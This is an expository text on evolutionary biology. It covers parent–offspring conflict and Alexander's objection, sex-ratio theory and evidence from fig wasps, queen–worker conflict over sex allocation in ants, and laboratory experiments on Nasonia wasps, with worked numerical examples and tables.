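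Frequent suckling, especially at night, delays the return of a mother's fertility. Haig revives an earlier hypothesis that babies evolved to wake and suckle at night partly because those who postponed the next birth in this way left more descendants.

### Alexander's objection

The biologist Richard Alexander rejected Trivers's theory in a paper on the evolution of social behaviour that also appeared in 1974. *Parent-Offspring Conflict and Manipulation* (2013), a chapter that introduces the paper and reprints part of it, describes his alternative, in which parents manipulate their young and win any conflict with them. One of his two arguments was that parents can impose the outcome that suits them, so it makes no difference what the young would gain from more care.

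His other argument was about inheritance and, if correct, would rule out the conflict even if the young were strong. Suppose a gene makes a chick take more than is optimal for the parent. The chick benefits, but when it grows up it passes the gene to its own chicks, which take too much from it in turn. It therefore raises fewer young than a parent without the gene, which cancels its earlier gain, so it seems that such a gene could never spread.

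Counting copies of the gene shows why it can. Suppose parents without it raise ten surviving offspring, and one copy is enough to make a chick greedy. Greed raises the chick's own chance of surviving by 0.15 and lowers the expected number of surviving siblings by 0.2, so *B*/*C* is 0.75, inside the range where full siblings and parents disagree. When the gene is rare, a parent that carries it usually has one copy and a mate with none, so half their chicks inherit it.

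Without greed, five chicks with the gene and five without it would survive. Greed adds 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 survivors among the carriers. It also removes 5 × 0.2 = 1 survivor from among the greedy chicks' siblings, and half of this loss falls on carriers because half of each greedy chick's siblings carry the gene.

| Family | Surviving greedy young | Surviving restrained young | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
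| No chick has the gene | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Half the chicks have the gene | 5.25 | 4.5 | 9.75 |
| Every chick has the gene | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

Alexander was right that the parent loses, since it raises 9.75 young instead of ten. But 5.25 of them carry the gene for greed, compared with five if the gene had no effect. The gene spreads because it moves food from chicks without it to chicks with it. Once every chick is greedy, each parent raises only 9.5 young, yet restraint can't return. In a mixed family, half the chicks would carry a rare gene for restraint, and 4.5 of those carriers would survive. That is fewer than the 4.75 survivors from half of a family in which every chick is greedy.

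Alexander had compared parents by how many offspring they raise, but the gene's spread depends on how many of those offspring carry it. Richard Dawkins made this point in 1976. From 1978 Geoffrey Parker and Mark Macnair confirmed it with explicit genetic models, in which chicks beg for more food, which does them some harm, and their parents respond to the begging. Godfray thinks the intuitive appeal of Alexander's argument is largely why biologists accepted parent–offspring conflict more slowly than other ideas about selection among relatives.

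### Battleground and resolution

This reply does not refute Alexander's practical argument that greedy chicks gain nothing if parents ignore them. Godfray treats the argument as a simple theory of how the conflict ends, in which the parent always wins, and separates that question from whether a conflict exists.

The battleground is the gap between the best outcome for the parent and the best outcome for the offspring. The resolution is the outcome that evolves, given how much each side can influence it and the fitness each loses by doing so. To find the battleground, a theorist gives each side full control in turn and compares the results. Chokechaipaisarn and Gardner (2024), in *Density-dependent dispersal reduces conflict over the sex ratio*, do this for the mothers and fathers of haplodiploid wasps. With two foundresses to a patch and full dispersal, the best proportion of sons is 0.214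 for a mother but only 0.071 for her mate, who passes no genes to her sons. These figures don't show whether he can influence the proportion. Biologists usually assume that mothers have more control, because in species where males die after mating a father can act only through his sperm.

In the food example, changing relatedness alone raises the offspring's optimum from one unit to four or sixteen, while the benefit and cost curves stay the same. The calculation uses no facts about strength or behaviour, but a biologist needs several such facts to predict how much food the offspring will actually get.

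Power depends on who can physically control the resource. A mother decides how much yolk goes into an egg before there is an embryo that could influence the amount. After birth the young may have more influence, as in mammals, where suckling suppresses the mother's fertility. Information can matter even when the parent has all the power. A parent that can't tell how hungry its young are may do best to respond to their calls, which gives the young a chance to exaggerate.

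The harm that begging does to the offspring can also decide who wins. Suppose that the parent gives one unit freely and then gives whatever more the offspring begs for, but that begging for each further unit reduces the offspring's net benefit by ¼. With full siblings, the offspring should then stop where 1/√*x* = ½ + ¼, at about 1.8 units instead of four. If the reduction is ½ or more per unit, the offspring never gains by begging, and the parent gets its optimum without resisting.

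The table gives the predictions for the food example when nothing else limits the side in control.

| Who controls the food | Amount with full siblings | Amount with half siblings | Effect of removing the offspring's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1 | 1 | None |
| Offspring | 4 | 16 | Falls to 1 |
| Both | Between 1 and 4 | Between 1 and 16 | Falls to 1 |

If parents have full control, the amount of care should not depend on whether a female's young have one father or several. If offspring have full control, each should get more care where half siblings are common, and parents should raise fewer young as a result. The last column assumes that the parent knows what its young need. A parent that relies on their calls for this information might feed silent young less even if it had full control.

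An intermediate outcome is easy to reconcile with almost any data, so predicting one is useful only when the model specifies where it should fall between the parent's and offspring's optima. The predictions of such models depend heavily on their details. Rodríguez-Gironés, Enquist and Cotton (1998), in *Instability of signaling resolution models of parent–offspring conflict*, simulated Godfray's model of begging as a costly signal of need and found that populations starting at its equilibrium soon left it. Parents can also try to influence their young, for example through hormones that affect their development. Del Giudice (2015), in *Plasticity as a developing trait*, reports that when such influences are costly to produce, models often predict a compromise between the two optima.

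### What would count as evidence

A noisy quarrel is weak evidence that parent and offspring have different optima. A young animal may scream from hunger while its parent searches for food, even though both would gain if it ate. It may also be fighting its siblings for a better place in the nest, without changing the total the parent provides.

Silence is equally weak evidence of agreement. An embryo can't beg for a larger egg, even if one would suit it better. *Resolution of evolutionary conflicts* (Härdling, Smith and colleagues, 2001) gives a model in which the amount of care settles between the original optima and the offspring don't beg at all. *Antagonistic Parent-Offspring Co-Adaptation* (Kölliker, Ridenhour and Gaba, 2010) gives one in which many combinations of begging and parental responsiveness produce the same amount of care. Noisy young with unresponsive parents in one population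 might therefore get as much food as quiet young with responsive parents in another.

Better evidence comes from changing the amount of care and measuring the effect on both the young that receive it and the parent's total output. If more care helps the present young but reduces the parent's total output, the interests of parent and young conflict over that range of care. Measuring how much care parents actually give then shows whether the outcome is closer to the parent's optimum or the offspring's.

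*Parent–offspring conflict and its outcome under uni- and biparental care* (Sahm, Prang and Steiger, 2022) reports measurements of this kind in burying beetles, which raise their larvae on small buried carcasses. A mother with few larvae may lay a second clutch on the same carcass. She then often closes the cavity where the first larvae feed, which helps preserve the meat but leaves those larvae without care. The experimenters gave each female zero to ten newly hatched larvae on a dead mouse, with or without a male partner. Of 544 females, 236 laid again. They raised more young in total than the rest, but their first larvae often did badly, and in 37 cases the whole first brood died.

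A single larva stopped more than half of the females without a partner from laying again. Yet females given no larvae, most of which laid again, went on to raise more young than those that stayed with their single larva. Sahm and colleagues conclude that the outcome was closer to the offspring's optimum. This fits poorly with existing models of conflict resolution, which they describe as predicting either an intermediate outcome or one close to the parent's optimum.

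The experiment gives good evidence that a second clutch can help the mother and harm her first larvae, but weaker evidence that the larvae were winning. The experimenters set the brood sizes but not which females laid again, and those that did may have been in better condition. A small brood might also be a sign of egg predators or a shortage of sperm, in which case a second clutch would be less likely to succeed than the laboratory results suggest. The experimenters also did not follow the females to later carcasses, where the effort of a second clutch might have left them with fewer offspring. Sahm and colleagues found no sign of such an effect in the females' weight, and they note that females can lay up to five replacement clutches.

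Females with a male partner needed five larvae, not one, before most of them stopped laying. The larvae may have less influence over a mother who shares the feeding, or she may gain more from a second clutch when a male is there to supply sperm and help preserve the carcass. The first explanation changes the resolution of the conflict, while the second changes the battleground, because it alters what is best for the mother. Sahm and colleagues suggest looking for a chemical through which larvae suppress egg-laying. If blocking such a chemical led mothers to lay again and raise more young over their lifetimes, it would greatly strengthen the case that the larvae had been winning the conflict.

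## Comparisons across species: fig wasps and ants

Hamilton's formula applies to any species whose sons compete for mates where they were born, so biologists can test it by comparing species as well as by experimenting on one. The wasps that pollinate figs suit such comparisons unusually well, because there are more than a thousand species, which all breed in much the same way but differ in how many foundresses usually share a fig.

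A fig is a hollow ball lined with tiny flowers. A female wasp carrying pollen squeezes in through a narrow opening at the tip, often losing her wings on the way. She pollinates the flowers, lays a single egg in each of a hundred or more, and in most species dies inside. Each larva grows in its own flower on food the tree supplies. The wingless sons emerge first, search for flowers that contain females, and chew a hole in each to mate with the female inside. They also cut a tunnel through the wall of the fig. The daughters pick up pollen, leave through the tunnel, and have a day or two to find another tree whose figs are ready. Herre, Jandér and Machado (2008), in *Evolutionary Ecology of Figs and Their Associates*, estimate that roughly one in a hundred succeeds in Panama.

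This life cycle comes close to what Hamilton assumed. Sons mate only in the fig where they were born, and the flight between trees mixes females from many figs, so two foundresses that meet are usually unrelated. The larvae seem to compete little for food, whereas *Nasonia* larvae share a single fly pupa. The foundresses' bodies also stay in the fig, so a biologist who opens it weeks later can count the mothers as well as their sons and daughters. In some species, however, the foundresses crawl out again after laying, and in a few the males leave to look for mates in other figs.

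### The first tests

Hamilton himself tested the formula on fig wasps in a 1979 paper that also gave a version for haplodiploid species. The broods he studied contained far fewer sons than the formula predicted. He concluded that "either the facts are misleading or the theory needs to be modified".

In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Sex Ratios, Mainly in Fig Wasps*, Frank (1983) controlled the number of foundresses instead of relying, as earlier work had, on figs that wasps had entered by themselves. He studied two species in the Everglades and on Key Largo in Florida. The proportion of sons rose with the number of foundresses, as expected, but was consistently lower than predicted. Frank thought the likeliest reasons were that foundresses in the same fig lay different numbers of eggs and that local populations of wasps differ genetically. When he published a fuller test in 1985, he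 still thought it too early to claim that the predictions closely matched the data.

In the same year Allen Herre, working in Panama, tested the prediction that more inbred species lay a smaller proportion of sons, even in figs with the same number of foundresses. He estimated each species' inbreeding by counting the dead foundresses in its figs. If matings within a fig are random and every fig releases about the same number of daughters, the chance that a female mates with her brother is the average of 1/*n* over all figs, where *n* is the number of foundresses in a fig. Suppose 80% of one species' figs have one foundress and 20% have two. The average is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the predicted proportion of sons in a two-foundress fig is 0.18. In a species with the percentages reversed, the average is 0.6 and the prediction is 0.21.

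A difference of three percentage points is hard to detect. Greeff and Kjellberg, whose review of fig wasps supplied some of the theory above, say only that some evidence supports this part of it. Shared ancestry also complicates comparisons between species. Lone foundresses in the genus *Ceratosolen* produce proportionally many more sons than those in *Pegoscapus*. This fits Herre's prediction, since *Ceratosolen* foundresses tend to be alone less often, but the males' behavior could also explain it. Many *Ceratosolen* males work together to cut through a tough fig wall, then leave the fig and become food for ants that might otherwise attack the females. Only a few *Pegoscapus* males help cut the tunnel. Dozens of species from these two genera may therefore amount to little more than one comparison between two ways of life.

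Herre reported in 1987 that sex ratios were closer to the predictions in situations that a species met often than in those it rarely met. Natural selection should produce this pattern. If only one fig in a hundred contains two foundresses, about 2% of females share a fig. A mistake that reduces their fitness by 1% lowers the average by only 0.02%, so selection will remove it slowly. The finding supports the idea that selection is responsible for the fit, since there is no obvious reason why a side effect of crowding should be more accurate in familiar conditions. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any poor fit to rarity. Rare situations also provide fewer figs to count, so their averages will tend to be further from the prediction by chance, and the analysis has to allow for this.

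By 1997 the mismatch between predictions and data that had troubled Hamilton seemed to have disappeared. Herre and four colleagues reviewed 23 species of fig wasp and noted the irony that Hamilton's own data apparently fit his predictions least well.

### Thirty-six data sets

Greeff and Kjellberg collected 36 data sets from 25 species and reached a much less favourable verdict in 2022, although the predicted direction holds almost everywhere. The proportion of sons fell as foundresses were added in only two of the 33 data sets that included figs with two foundresses, and in only one of the 25 that included figs with three.

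The numbers fit less well. With two foundresses, the proportion of sons in the average brood was 0.015 below the prediction, and 16 of 24 species were below it. With three, the proportion was 0.043 below, and 17 of 20 species were below. The errors are mostly in one direction and grow as foundresses are added, which we wouldn't expect if they were random. The formula probably leaves something out, or else researchers are measuring something wrongly.

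Most of the estimated gain in fitness comes from favouring daughters at all, which might explain why wasps get the direction right and the numbers slightly wrong. In a population where every other female lays half sons, consider a female who always lays three sons in every fourteen eggs, the best ratio for two haplodiploid foundresses. She has 57% more fitness than the others when she is alone in a fig and 23% more when she shares it with one of them, and she doesn't need to detect which situation she is in. Once every female lays three sons in fourteen, one who also cuts her sons to a tenth of her eggs when alone gains about 15% in those figs. Adjusting to a large crowd would also raise fitness, but crowds are rare in a species that averages two foundresses per fig. Controlling the number of sons precisely, instead of leaving the sex of each egg to chance, adds just over 1% in two-foundress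 figs.

A female-biased sex ratio is therefore strong evidence that selection has responded to local mate competition. It is much less certain that selection also produced the wasps' adjustment of the ratio to each additional foundress, and the answer depends partly on how they make that adjustment.

### Sons first

Wasps might adjust their sex ratio without detecting other females. Kjellberg, Bronstein and colleagues (2005), in *Clutch size*, counted the offspring of lone foundresses in six species and found that smaller clutches contained a higher proportion of sons. Foundresses that share a fig usually lay fewer eggs each. The proportion of sons would therefore rise with the number of foundresses even if each female responded only to how many eggs she had laid.

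Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, showed that this pattern arises because mothers lay mostly sons first and then mostly daughters, so anything that stops them early leaves a higher proportion of sons. They let one female into each fig and killed her with an injection of ether after one, two, four, six or eight hours, leaving other females to lay undisturbed. Trees often drop figs that have received too little pollen, so the researchers later added two females whose egg-laying organs they had removed, which could pollinate but not lay. In all five species, 66–70% of the offspring from the first hour were sons, compared with 14–21% over a whole lifetime of laying.

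Suppose, for example, that 14 of a fig wasp's first 20 eggs are sons, and that one in every 20 eggs after that is a son. She has room for 200 eggs if she is alone, while two or more foundresses have room for 240 in total.

| Foundresses | Eggs laid by each | Sons of each | Proportion of sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 23 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 120 | 19 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 80 | 17 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 60 | 16 | 0.27 |

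The proportion more than doubles because each female runs out of room sooner, although none has changed her behaviour in response to the others. A biologist who had only the last column might well conclude that the wasps were responding to the number of rivals.

Wang and colleagues also put up to 70 foundresses at once into figs of one species. The proportion of sons rose to 70%, about the same as in the first hour of laying and well above the limit of one half in Hamilton's formula. When they let foundresses in a few at a time, so that they got in each other's way less, the proportion of sons was lower in three of the four species they report. They concluded that these wasps do not adjust their sex ratio to local mate competition at all.

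That goes too far. Greeff and Kjellberg point out that selection can't have shaped a response to 70 foundresses if wasps never meet so many, so the experiment reveals the mechanism but doesn't test adaptation. Laying sons first may itself have evolved because it works. A female who arrives late and finds few free flowers will automatically lay a small, mostly male clutch, which in theory is her best response when a rival has already laid a larger one. The habit occurs in three genera whose last common ancestor lived more than 70 million years ago, so selection may have maintained it since then.

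A useful habit can have effects that it did not evolve to produce. Females of *Kradibia tentacularis* often leave one fig and lay in another, where they start again with sons. This restart could be an adaptation to a new group of competitors, but it may be older than the habit of moving between figs. Females of *Ceratosolen fusciceps* do not enter a second fig in nature, yet they also started again with sons when experimenters moved them into one.

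### Species that add sons

Running out of room can reduce the number of sons a mother lays but can't increase it, so the number of sons per mother is more informative than the proportion. In 13 of the 25 species that Greeff and Kjellberg reviewed, mothers in two-foundress figs had more sons each than lone mothers did. In 12 species, the number stayed the same or fell less than the number of daughters did. Three species are in both groups because different data sets gave different results, and few researchers had published the counts needed to test the differences statistically. Still, three of Wang's five species are among the 13 in which mothers had more sons, one of them based on Wang's own data.

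Two experiments provide stronger evidence. In *Elisabethiella baijnathi*, researchers put a normal female in a fig with companions whose egg-laying organs had been cut off. The experiment on *Blastophaga nipponica* used irradiated companions, whose eggs did not develop. All the surviving offspring therefore had one mother, and in both species she produced more sons than she would have alone. She must have been responding to the other females or to something they did. The *Blastophaga* females produced extra sons only if the second wasp arrived within about half an hour of the first. A second wasp that arrived after four hours made no difference, perhaps because the first had already laid most of her male eggs.

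Some wasps seem to use even more information. In *Testing models of facultative sex ratio adjustment in the pollinating fig wasp*, Greeff and Newman (2010) let two females of *Platyscapa awekei* into each fig and used genetic markers to assign 2,489 offspring from 28 figs to their mothers. They compared a model in which a mother knows only the size of her own clutch with one in which she also knows the size of her rival's. The data were 36 times more probable under the second model. Large females hold smaller ones in the air to keep them from laying, and each may learn from this contact how many eggs the other is likely to lay. The wasps' sex ratios were still not optimal, since the larger clutches contained too few sons. The typical loss of fitness was about 1%.

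*Kradibia tentacularis* does not seem to use this information. An early study reported that its females respond to a second foundress, but two later studies did not replicate the result and found that females respond only to their own clutch size. This makes sense because females of this species often leave the fig after laying, so the number present does not reliably indicate the number of mothers.

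Females that do adjust their sex ratio to the presence of other females can respond to females of the wrong species. A cue is the observable quantity to which an organism responds, which can differ from the quantity that matters to its fitness. For a fig wasp mother, what matters is how many daughters of other mothers her sons will be able to mate with. *Ceratosolen galili* shares its host fig with another species, *C. arabicus*. A *C. galili* mother's extra sons can't have offspring with *C. arabicus* females, so the presence of a *C. arabicus* foundress shouldn't affect her sex ratio. Greeff and Kjellberg report that she nevertheless adjusts it as if a rival of her own species were present. Strategic reasoning therefore predicts her behaviour correctly in a fig that contains only her own species, but incorrectly in one shared with *C. arabicus*. To predict both, a biologist would need to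 know which cue she uses.

### What a count of dead wasps can miss

The number of dead foundresses in a fig can overstate how many mothers of the same species competed there. Biologists who find two usually assume that both were mothers, that they laid about equally and that they belonged to one species. *Cryptic species of fig-pollinating wasps* (Molbo, Machado and colleagues, 2003) used genetic markers to check this in Panama. In four of the eight fig species sampled, what biologists had taken for one species of pollinator was two. Of 46 fruits from one fig species that each contained more than one dead foundress, only ten had offspring from more than one mother, and in five of those ten the mothers belonged to different species. Only five of the 46 fruits therefore had the competition between mothers of the same species that biologists had assumed in all of them.

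Using the true number of mothers brought the observed sex ratios significantly closer to the predictions. With the very high inbreeding that Molbo and colleagues measured, the formula predicts about 17% sons for two mothers, whereas lone mothers averaged 8%. So whenever one of two dead females had left no offspring, someone counting bodies would find about nine percentage points fewer sons than predicted. If this happened in one two-foundress fig in six, it would account for an average shortfall of 0.015 in the proportion of sons. Such miscounting might also have affected Hamilton's data, because foundresses of the species he studied are now known to fight, sometimes to the death.

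The discovery also helped the theory in another way. The rarer of the two hidden species in that fig made up only about a fifth of the wasps, so its females should more often have been the only mothers of their species in a fruit, and it should have had a more inbred history. Its lone foundresses laid a lower proportion of sons than those of the more common species, as Herre's argument about inbreeding predicts. Herre and colleagues concluded that the theory fit the data even more precisely than earlier studies had suggested.

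Correcting some errors in the counts, however, would make the theory fit worse. If foundresses crawl out of the fig before they die, a count of bodies is too low, and so is the predicted proportion of sons. With the correct count, those broods would look even more short of sons. Greeff and Kjellberg note that foundresses leave the fig in many species. Frank also found fewer sons than predicted in experiments where he knew how many females had entered each fig. Some of his females may have stopped others from laying, but only genetic tests could show how often.

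Counting adult offspring can also mislead, because the theory predicts the sex ratio of eggs. One study of *Ceratosolen fusciceps* estimated that 23% of male larvae die but only about 4% of females. If 21% of a mother's eggs were male, deaths at those rates would reduce the proportion of males to about 18% among the adults, more than enough to explain the average shortfall in two-foundress figs. But in *C. arabicus*, females are more likely to die. Researchers have measured sex differences in mortality in too few species to say whether these differences cause the general excess of daughters.

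Until researchers have genotyped whole broods and measured larval deaths in many more species, neither a close match nor a gap of one or two percentage points can be strong evidence for or against the formula. Greeff and Kjellberg found no species that satisfied both the formula's predictions and its assumptions, and a species can match the prediction because two errors cancel.

### Wasps whose sons can fly

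Many other wasps lay eggs in figs without pollinating them, usually by piercing the fruit from outside. Researchers can test the theory by comparing these species, without having to count foundresses. In some species the males are wingless and mate inside the fig, in others they have wings and mostly mate after leaving, and a few species have both kinds. The theory predicts that the proportion of sons will be closer to half in species where brothers compete less with each other inside the fig.

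Fellowes, Compton and Cook (1999), in *Sex allocation and local mate competition in Old World non-pollinating fig wasps*, compared 44 species of these wasps from Australia, South Africa, Malaysia and Papua New Guinea. The median proportion of sons was 0.38 in species with wingless males, 0.47 in species with winged males and 0.42 in species with both. Only the difference between the wingless and winged groups was statistically significant.

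Species with a recent common ancestor may have similar sex ratios because they inherited them from it. Fellowes and colleagues therefore also compared separate branches of the family tree, so that no stretch of evolutionary history counted twice. This left only five comparisons, but in all five the branch where a smaller share of males had wings also had the lower proportion of sons. If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, all five would fit this pattern one time in 32.

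Among the species with wingless males, those that occupied a larger share of the figs in a crop also had a higher proportion of sons, and more foundresses probably share each fig in these species. Species with winged males did not show this pattern, as one would expect if they mate mostly outside the fig. The researchers also examined three species separately and found no sign that females adjusted their sex ratios to how common their species was in a crop. But they had only four to nine crops for each species, so they could easily have missed an effect.

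These results support Hamilton's explanation of why species differ. They would be hard to explain by females running out of room, which has no obvious connection with whether their sons have wings. The results provide little evidence about whether an individual female responds to her circumstances.

### Who decides in an ant colony?

A fig wasp mother alone controls the sex of her eggs, and nobody rears her young. An ant queen lays the eggs, but the workers, her sterile or nearly sterile daughters, feed the larvae and can neglect or kill them. Besides new workers, the colony raises young queens and males that will leave to breed, and the queen and workers have different interests in how it divides resources between the two.

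Trivers and Hare (1976) found the difference by combining Hamilton's account of relatedness with Fisher's theory of the sex ratio. The simplest case is a colony with one queen, who has mated once, and workers who lay no eggs. The queen, like any outbred haplodiploid mother, is more closely related to her sons than to her daughters, but females contribute twice as much as males to later generations, and the two effects cancel.

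The two do not cancel for a worker. Her relatedness is ¾ to a full sister but only ½ to a brother, because the queen had a ½ chance of also passing the worker any gene copy he carries.

| Whose interests | Relatedness to a young queen | Relatedness to a male | Relative value, with females counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | ½ | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Worker | ¾ | ½ | 3 to 1 |

(Many accounts include the factor of two in the relatedness itself and give ¾ for a sister and ¼ for a brother. The ratio is the same.)

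If all colonies invest equally in the two sexes, a worker gains three times as much from a unit of food given to a sister as from one given to a brother. As colonies shift towards females, males become scarce and each one mates more often. When colonies invest three times as much in females as in males, a unit of food invested in males produces three times as many offspring as a unit invested in females. This exactly offsets a worker's lower relatedness to her brothers, so 3:1 is the stable ratio if workers are in control. If the queen is in control, the stable ratio is 1:1. At 3:1, she could triple the number of grandchildren she gets from a unit of food by moving it from daughters to sons.

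Trivers and Hare tested this with published counts and weights from about twenty species of ants, using the dry weight of young queens and males as a measure of investment. The ratios varied widely but averaged around 3:1 in favour of females. Trivers and Hare also looked at slave-making ants, which steal the young of other species and use them as workers. The slaves are unrelated to the brood they rear and have nothing to gain by favouring either sex, so the queen should get the ratio that suits her. Investment in slave-making species was close to 1:1.

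Richard Alexander, the critic of parent–offspring conflict, and Paul Sherman disputed these results in 1977. They argued that local mate competition could explain an excess of females just as well, even if the queen controlled the ratio. They also objected that the ratios varied too much to support a figure of 3:1. Many queens mate more than once, they added, and some workers lay eggs, both of which change the prediction. With two equally successful fathers, for example, a worker's average relatedness to the queen's daughters falls to ½, and the worker's preferred ratio falls to 2:1.

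Their criticism of the numbers has held up better than their alternative explanation. Jacobus Boomsma showed in 1989 that dry weight exaggerates the energy needed to raise young queens relative to males, because males use more energy for their size. Correcting for this brings the average below 3:1, though it still favours females in species with one queen per colony. This average might mean that workers have partial control, that they have full control in species where queens mate more than once, or that brothers sometimes compete for mates. Averages across species can't easily separate these explanations.

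### Colonies that specialise

Boomsma and Grafen found a better test in 1990 and 1991, using differences between colonies of the same species. Suppose that half the queens in a population have mated once and half twice, and that the population as a whole invests 2.5 times as much in females as in males. A unit of food given to males then produces 2.5 times as many offspring as a unit given to females. Workers whose mother mated once value females three times as much as males, so they should raise only females. Workers whose mother mated twice value females only twice as much, so they should raise only males. Biologists call this division "split sex ratios". Local mate competition would shift the ratio for the whole population, but it doesn't explain why colonies would divide according to how often their queens had mated.

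Liselotte Sundström reported this pattern in the wood ant *Formica truncorum* in 1994. Colonies whose queen had mated once produced mostly females, and those whose queen had mated several times produced mostly males. Two years later she, Michel Chapuisat and Laurent Keller found out how the same pattern arises in a related species, *Formica exsecta*. Queens in both kinds of colony laid a similar proportion of male eggs. But by the pupal stage, males were much scarcer in colonies whose queen had mated once, which implied that the workers had been eliminating their brothers.

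This is good evidence that workers can win the conflict with their queen over the sex ratio. The queen sets the sex ratio of the eggs, so the difference between that ratio and the ratio among the pupae measures the workers' influence. The researchers could not control how often each queen mated, and queens that mate more may differ in other ways, but it is hard to see why such a difference would make workers kill males only in the colonies where relatedness favors it.

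If some colonies raise mostly males and others mostly females, that does not by itself show that relatedness is responsible. *Egg-Laying "Intermorphs" in the Ant Crematogaster smithi* describes a species in which most colonies specialise in one sex. The number of workers did not predict which sex a colony raised, and neither did the number of "intermorphs", egg-laying females intermediate between workers and queens.

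Fire ants are a clear case of the queen having more influence than the workers. In the single-queen form of *Solenopsis invicta*, each queen mates once, so workers in all colonies should favour the same ratio. Yet some colonies raise mostly males and others mostly females. In 2001 Luc Passera, Serge Aron and colleagues swapped queens between the two kinds of colony, leaving the workers in place. Within weeks, each colony began to produce the sex ratio of its new queen's original colony. Queens from male-producing colonies laid a higher proportion of unfertilised eggs. If the workers had been in control, changing the queen should have made little difference.

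In a 2008 meta-analysis of studies of ants, bees and wasps, Joël Meunier, Stuart West and Michel Chapuisat found that differences in relatedness caused by the number of mates or by the replacement of a queen explained about 21% of the variation in sex allocation among colonies. Differences in the number of queens, which also affect relatedness, explained about 5%. The theory had predicted the direction of both effects. As *Why put all your eggs in one basket?* explains, workers in colonies with fewer queens are more closely related to each other and should raise more females. An effect of 21% is substantial for field data on animals, but most of the variation is left to other causes, which may include food supply, the age of the colony and the queen's own influence.

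Relatedness determines what queens and workers would each gain, but not whose interests prevail. The queen first decides whether to fertilise each egg, and the workers later decide which larvae to feed and which to kill. Workers can kill brothers, as *Formica* workers do, but they can't turn an unfertilised egg into a sister, so a queen who lays few fertilised eggs limits how many sisters they can raise. To predict a colony's sex ratio, a biologist must therefore know how many fertilised eggs the queen lays and whether the workers can tell male larvae from female ones early enough that killing the males saves much food.

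## Laboratory experiments on individual parasitoid wasps

*Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp whose larvae grow in fly pupae, mates and lays its eggs in a glass tube, where an experimenter can control what each female encounters. This is much harder with fig wasps, which lay their eggs inside closed fruit. In *Nasonia*, a guide for researchers and teachers, Werren (2000) explains why the species suits experiments. A generation takes two weeks, and host pupae can be bought from a school-science supplier. Males and females look different about three days before they emerge, so an experimenter can separate them and choose each female's mate. The experimenter can then decide how many pupae she gets, whether another female has already used them, and how long ago.

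Some laboratory strains have red eyes instead of the usual dark ones. The mutation is recessive, but a female that mates within her own strain has only offspring with that strain's eye colour. So if a red-eyed and a dark-eyed female lay eggs in the same pupa, a biologist can count each mother's sons and daughters separately.

### The second female's brood

John Werren, who wrote the guide, had used this method twenty years earlier in the best-known test on individual wasps of Hamilton's theory. He let one female lay in a pupa, then gave the pupa to a second female with a different eye colour. Laying in a host that already holds another female's eggs is called superparasitism. If the second female lays within about two days of the first, both broods emerge together and both females' sons compete to mate with all the daughters.

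The second female's best sex ratio depends on how many eggs she adds. If a proportion *r* of the first brood are sons, and the second brood is *T* times as large as the first, her daughters plus her sons' matings are greatest when her proportion of sons is

[√(*r*(1 + *T*)/2) − *r*]/*T*.

Suppose the first female has laid 40 eggs, of which 4 are sons, and the second lays 10. Then *r* is 0.1, *T* is ¼, and the formula gives 0.6, or six sons.

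| Sons among her 10 eggs | Her daughters | Her sons' matings | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 21 | 27 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| 8 | 2 | 25.3 | 27.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 25.7 | 25.7 |

If the second female laid one son in ten, as a lone female might, she would lose more than a third of the best payoff. With the same first brood, the predicted proportion of sons is 35% when her brood is half as large as the first, 22% when it is equal and 14% when it is twice as large. If her brood is less than about a seventh as large, she should lay only sons. Accounting for haplodiploid inheritance would lower the intermediate figures somewhat.

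Werren's second females followed this curve on average, although individual broods varied widely around it. Small second broods were mostly or entirely male, and large ones were mostly female.

Running out of room could explain much of the pattern in fig wasps, but it doesn't explain this one. Holditch and colleagues quote a later finding by Werren that the sex ratio of a female laying in a fresh pupa does not depend on her brood size. A shortage of sperm would be more likely to add sons to large broods than to small ones. Larval deaths are a more serious alternative, since they could make a second brood both smaller and more male. But to turn a brood with 10% sons into one with 60%, more than nine in ten daughters would have to die while every son survived.

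### Which cues the wasps use

A female that meets rivals on a patch usually meets their eggs too, so if she produces more sons, either could be the cause. Shuker and West (2004) separated the two effects in *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation*. The presence of other females' eggs caused most of the increase in sons, and the presence of the females themselves had a smaller effect. This was true even when several females were on the patch at once, a case where biologists had usually assumed that each female responded directly to the others.

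Eggs are a better cue than the presence of a rival, because a rival that leaves a pupa without laying provides no mates for anyone's sons. But a female that lays before her rivals will find no eggs to respond to, so two females in the same tube may produce quite different sex ratios, depending on which reached each pupa first. Shuker and West suggest that this reliance on eggs may explain some of the variation in *Nasonia* sex ratios.

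Wild wasps seem to use the same cue as wasps in the laboratory. Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues, in *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, used genetic markers to work out which mothers had laid in which pupae. A female's sex ratio in a pupa reflected how many eggs she had laid there relative to the other females, as in Werren's experiment. The number of females that had laid on the whole patch had no direct effect. This is a limitation, because males can walk from one pupa to the next, so the competition a son faces depends partly on other pupae.

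Females take some account of neighbouring pupae. In their 2005 experiment, Shuker and colleagues let females lay in one fresh pupa and one that a rival had used. To measure the payoffs for their model, they first put together broods with different eye colours that emerged up to three days apart, and then identified the fathers of the next generation. They estimated that males from the earlier pupa were about three quarters as successful with females from the later pupa as the males that had grown up there. Males from the later pupa were only a fifth as successful with females from the earlier pupa as the males that had grown up with them.

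With these figures, the model predicted 14% sons in the fresh pupa for a female that laid eggs only there. The wasps laid 26% sons, well outside the margin of error. Under the model's assumptions, those extra sons would reduce a female's fitness by about 4%. For a female that used both pupae, the model predicted only daughters in the fresh one, but the wasps laid some sons there.

Shuker and colleagues suggest that their estimates of mating success may have been biased, or that the females didn't know enough about the first brood. The model may also have left out the risk that males from the neighboring pupa fail to arrive. A mother with no sons in the fresh pupa relies on those males to inseminate her daughters, so adding a few sons there would be a sensible precaution if the males sometimes didn't come.

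### Kin and other species

Theory also predicts that a female who has mated with her brother should specialise in daughters, because inbreeding makes daughters more valuable, and that females with unrelated mates should produce more sons. Ant colonies similarly differ in sex ratio according to how often their queens have mated.

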